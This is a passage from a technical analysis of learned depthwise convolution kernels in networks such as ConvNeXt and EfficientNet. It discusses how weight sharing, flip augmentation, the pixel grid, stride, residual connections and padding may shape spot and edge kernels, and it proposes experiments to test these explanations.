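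| What the outputs need | Best single kernel | Share of squared weight it covers | Kernels needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same blur | That blur | 100% | 1 |
| Lines at all angles | LoG | 67% | 3 |
| Edges at all angles | An edge at any one angle | 50% | 2 |

Sharing a kernel favours a round shape for lines but not for edges. This could be one reason why second derivatives are rare among depthwise kernels while first derivatives are common. The argument rests only on a calculation that assumes a squared error and perfectly even demand for all angles. The bottleneck experiments don't test it, because the layer after their retina also has spatial kernels and can build edges from round fields.

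There are also good reasons to doubt that sharing has much influence in a wide network. If three channels carry the same map, their kernels can cover lines at every angle without any of them being round, and a layer with hundreds of channels has room for such copies. The block's residual connection also carries the unfiltered map past the kernel, so later blocks can still use whatever the kernel removes. Finally, the error signal isn't restricted to a few dimensions, as it is in a narrow retina.

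The published counts don't support a strong effect of width either. ConvNeXt-Large has twice as many channels per stage as ConvNeXt-Tiny, yet the two have much the same proportions of spots and edges. Both are wide, so width might still have an effect in very narrow networks. One could test this by training depthwise networks with 2, 4, 8 and more channels, then applying the grating rule to their original weights.

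### The grid, stride and residual connections

Weight sharing doesn't determine the angle of an edge kernel, but the learned ones mostly follow the rows and columns. Weight decay doesn't favour the horizontal kernel $(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ over a diagonal one spread over the four direct neighbours. The diagonal kernel has four nonzero weights instead of two, but when both are scaled to give the same response to a slope, each has a sum of squared weights of 0.5.

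ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has far more centred vertical derivatives than horizontal ones. The square grid can't explain this difference, because it treats rows and columns alike. A possible cause outside the architecture is that standard ImageNet training randomly mirrors images left to right, which reverses the sign of horizontal derivatives but not vertical ones. The sum of a horizontal derivative over all positions therefore averages to zero across an image and its mirror image, so it has no linear relation to the class. A diagonal edge filter is half horizontal derivative, so it would also be at a disadvantage. Networks can still use horizontal derivatives through their nonlinear steps, which may be why some remain. Training without the mirroring, or with images flipped upside down instead, would test this.

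The pixel grid is a more plausible explanation for the half-pixel shifts. On a row of the finest possible stripes, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the centred difference compares pixels two steps apart and gives zero everywhere, while the difference between neighbouring pixels alternates between −1 and 1. A network that relies on fine detail would therefore benefit from comparing neighbours. A kernel of odd width can do this only off centre, whereas a kernel of even width could centre the comparison.

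Blurring helps layers that use stride to reduce resolution. If a layer keeps every second value of a striped row of alternating 1s and 0s, the result can be 1, 1, 1, the same as for a uniformly bright area. Blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 first gives ½ everywhere, which is the correct average. ConvNeXt's depthwise layers all have a stride of 1, so this benefit doesn't apply to their kernels.

Residual connections may help keep spots in the middle of the kernel. In a plain stack of layers, one layer can shift all its maps a pixel to the right and the next can shift them back, with no effect except at the borders. A residual connection adds the block's unshifted input to its output, so a shift inside the block would misalign the two. The off-centre squares in EfficientNet-B4 fit this explanation, because they are in a block that halves the resolution. Such a block has no residual connection because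 its input and output differ in size. But the single filter of Bertoni and colleagues was centred in a network without residual connections, so there must be other causes too.

Padding could be one of them. On a map 7 positions wide, a weight that lies $a$ columns and $b$ rows from the middle of a 7×7 kernel falls on the map, rather than on the padding, at $(7-|a|)(7-|b|)$ of the 49 positions. The central weight falls on the map at all 49 and a corner weight at 16, so about three times as many positions contribute to training the central weight. On a map 56 positions wide, a corner weight falls on the map 90% as often as the central one, so padding can't explain the centred spots in early layers. It doesn't fully explain the late crosses either, because the weight at the end of a cross's arm is stronger than the diagonal neighbour of the centre, even though it falls on the map at 28 positions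 and the neighbour at 36.

The bottleneck experiments can't separate these influences, because their networks all use 9×9 kernels, a stride of 1 and no residual connections. Removing the residual connections from a small depthwise network, and separately replacing its zero padding with copied values, would show whether either change moves the spots away from the centre.
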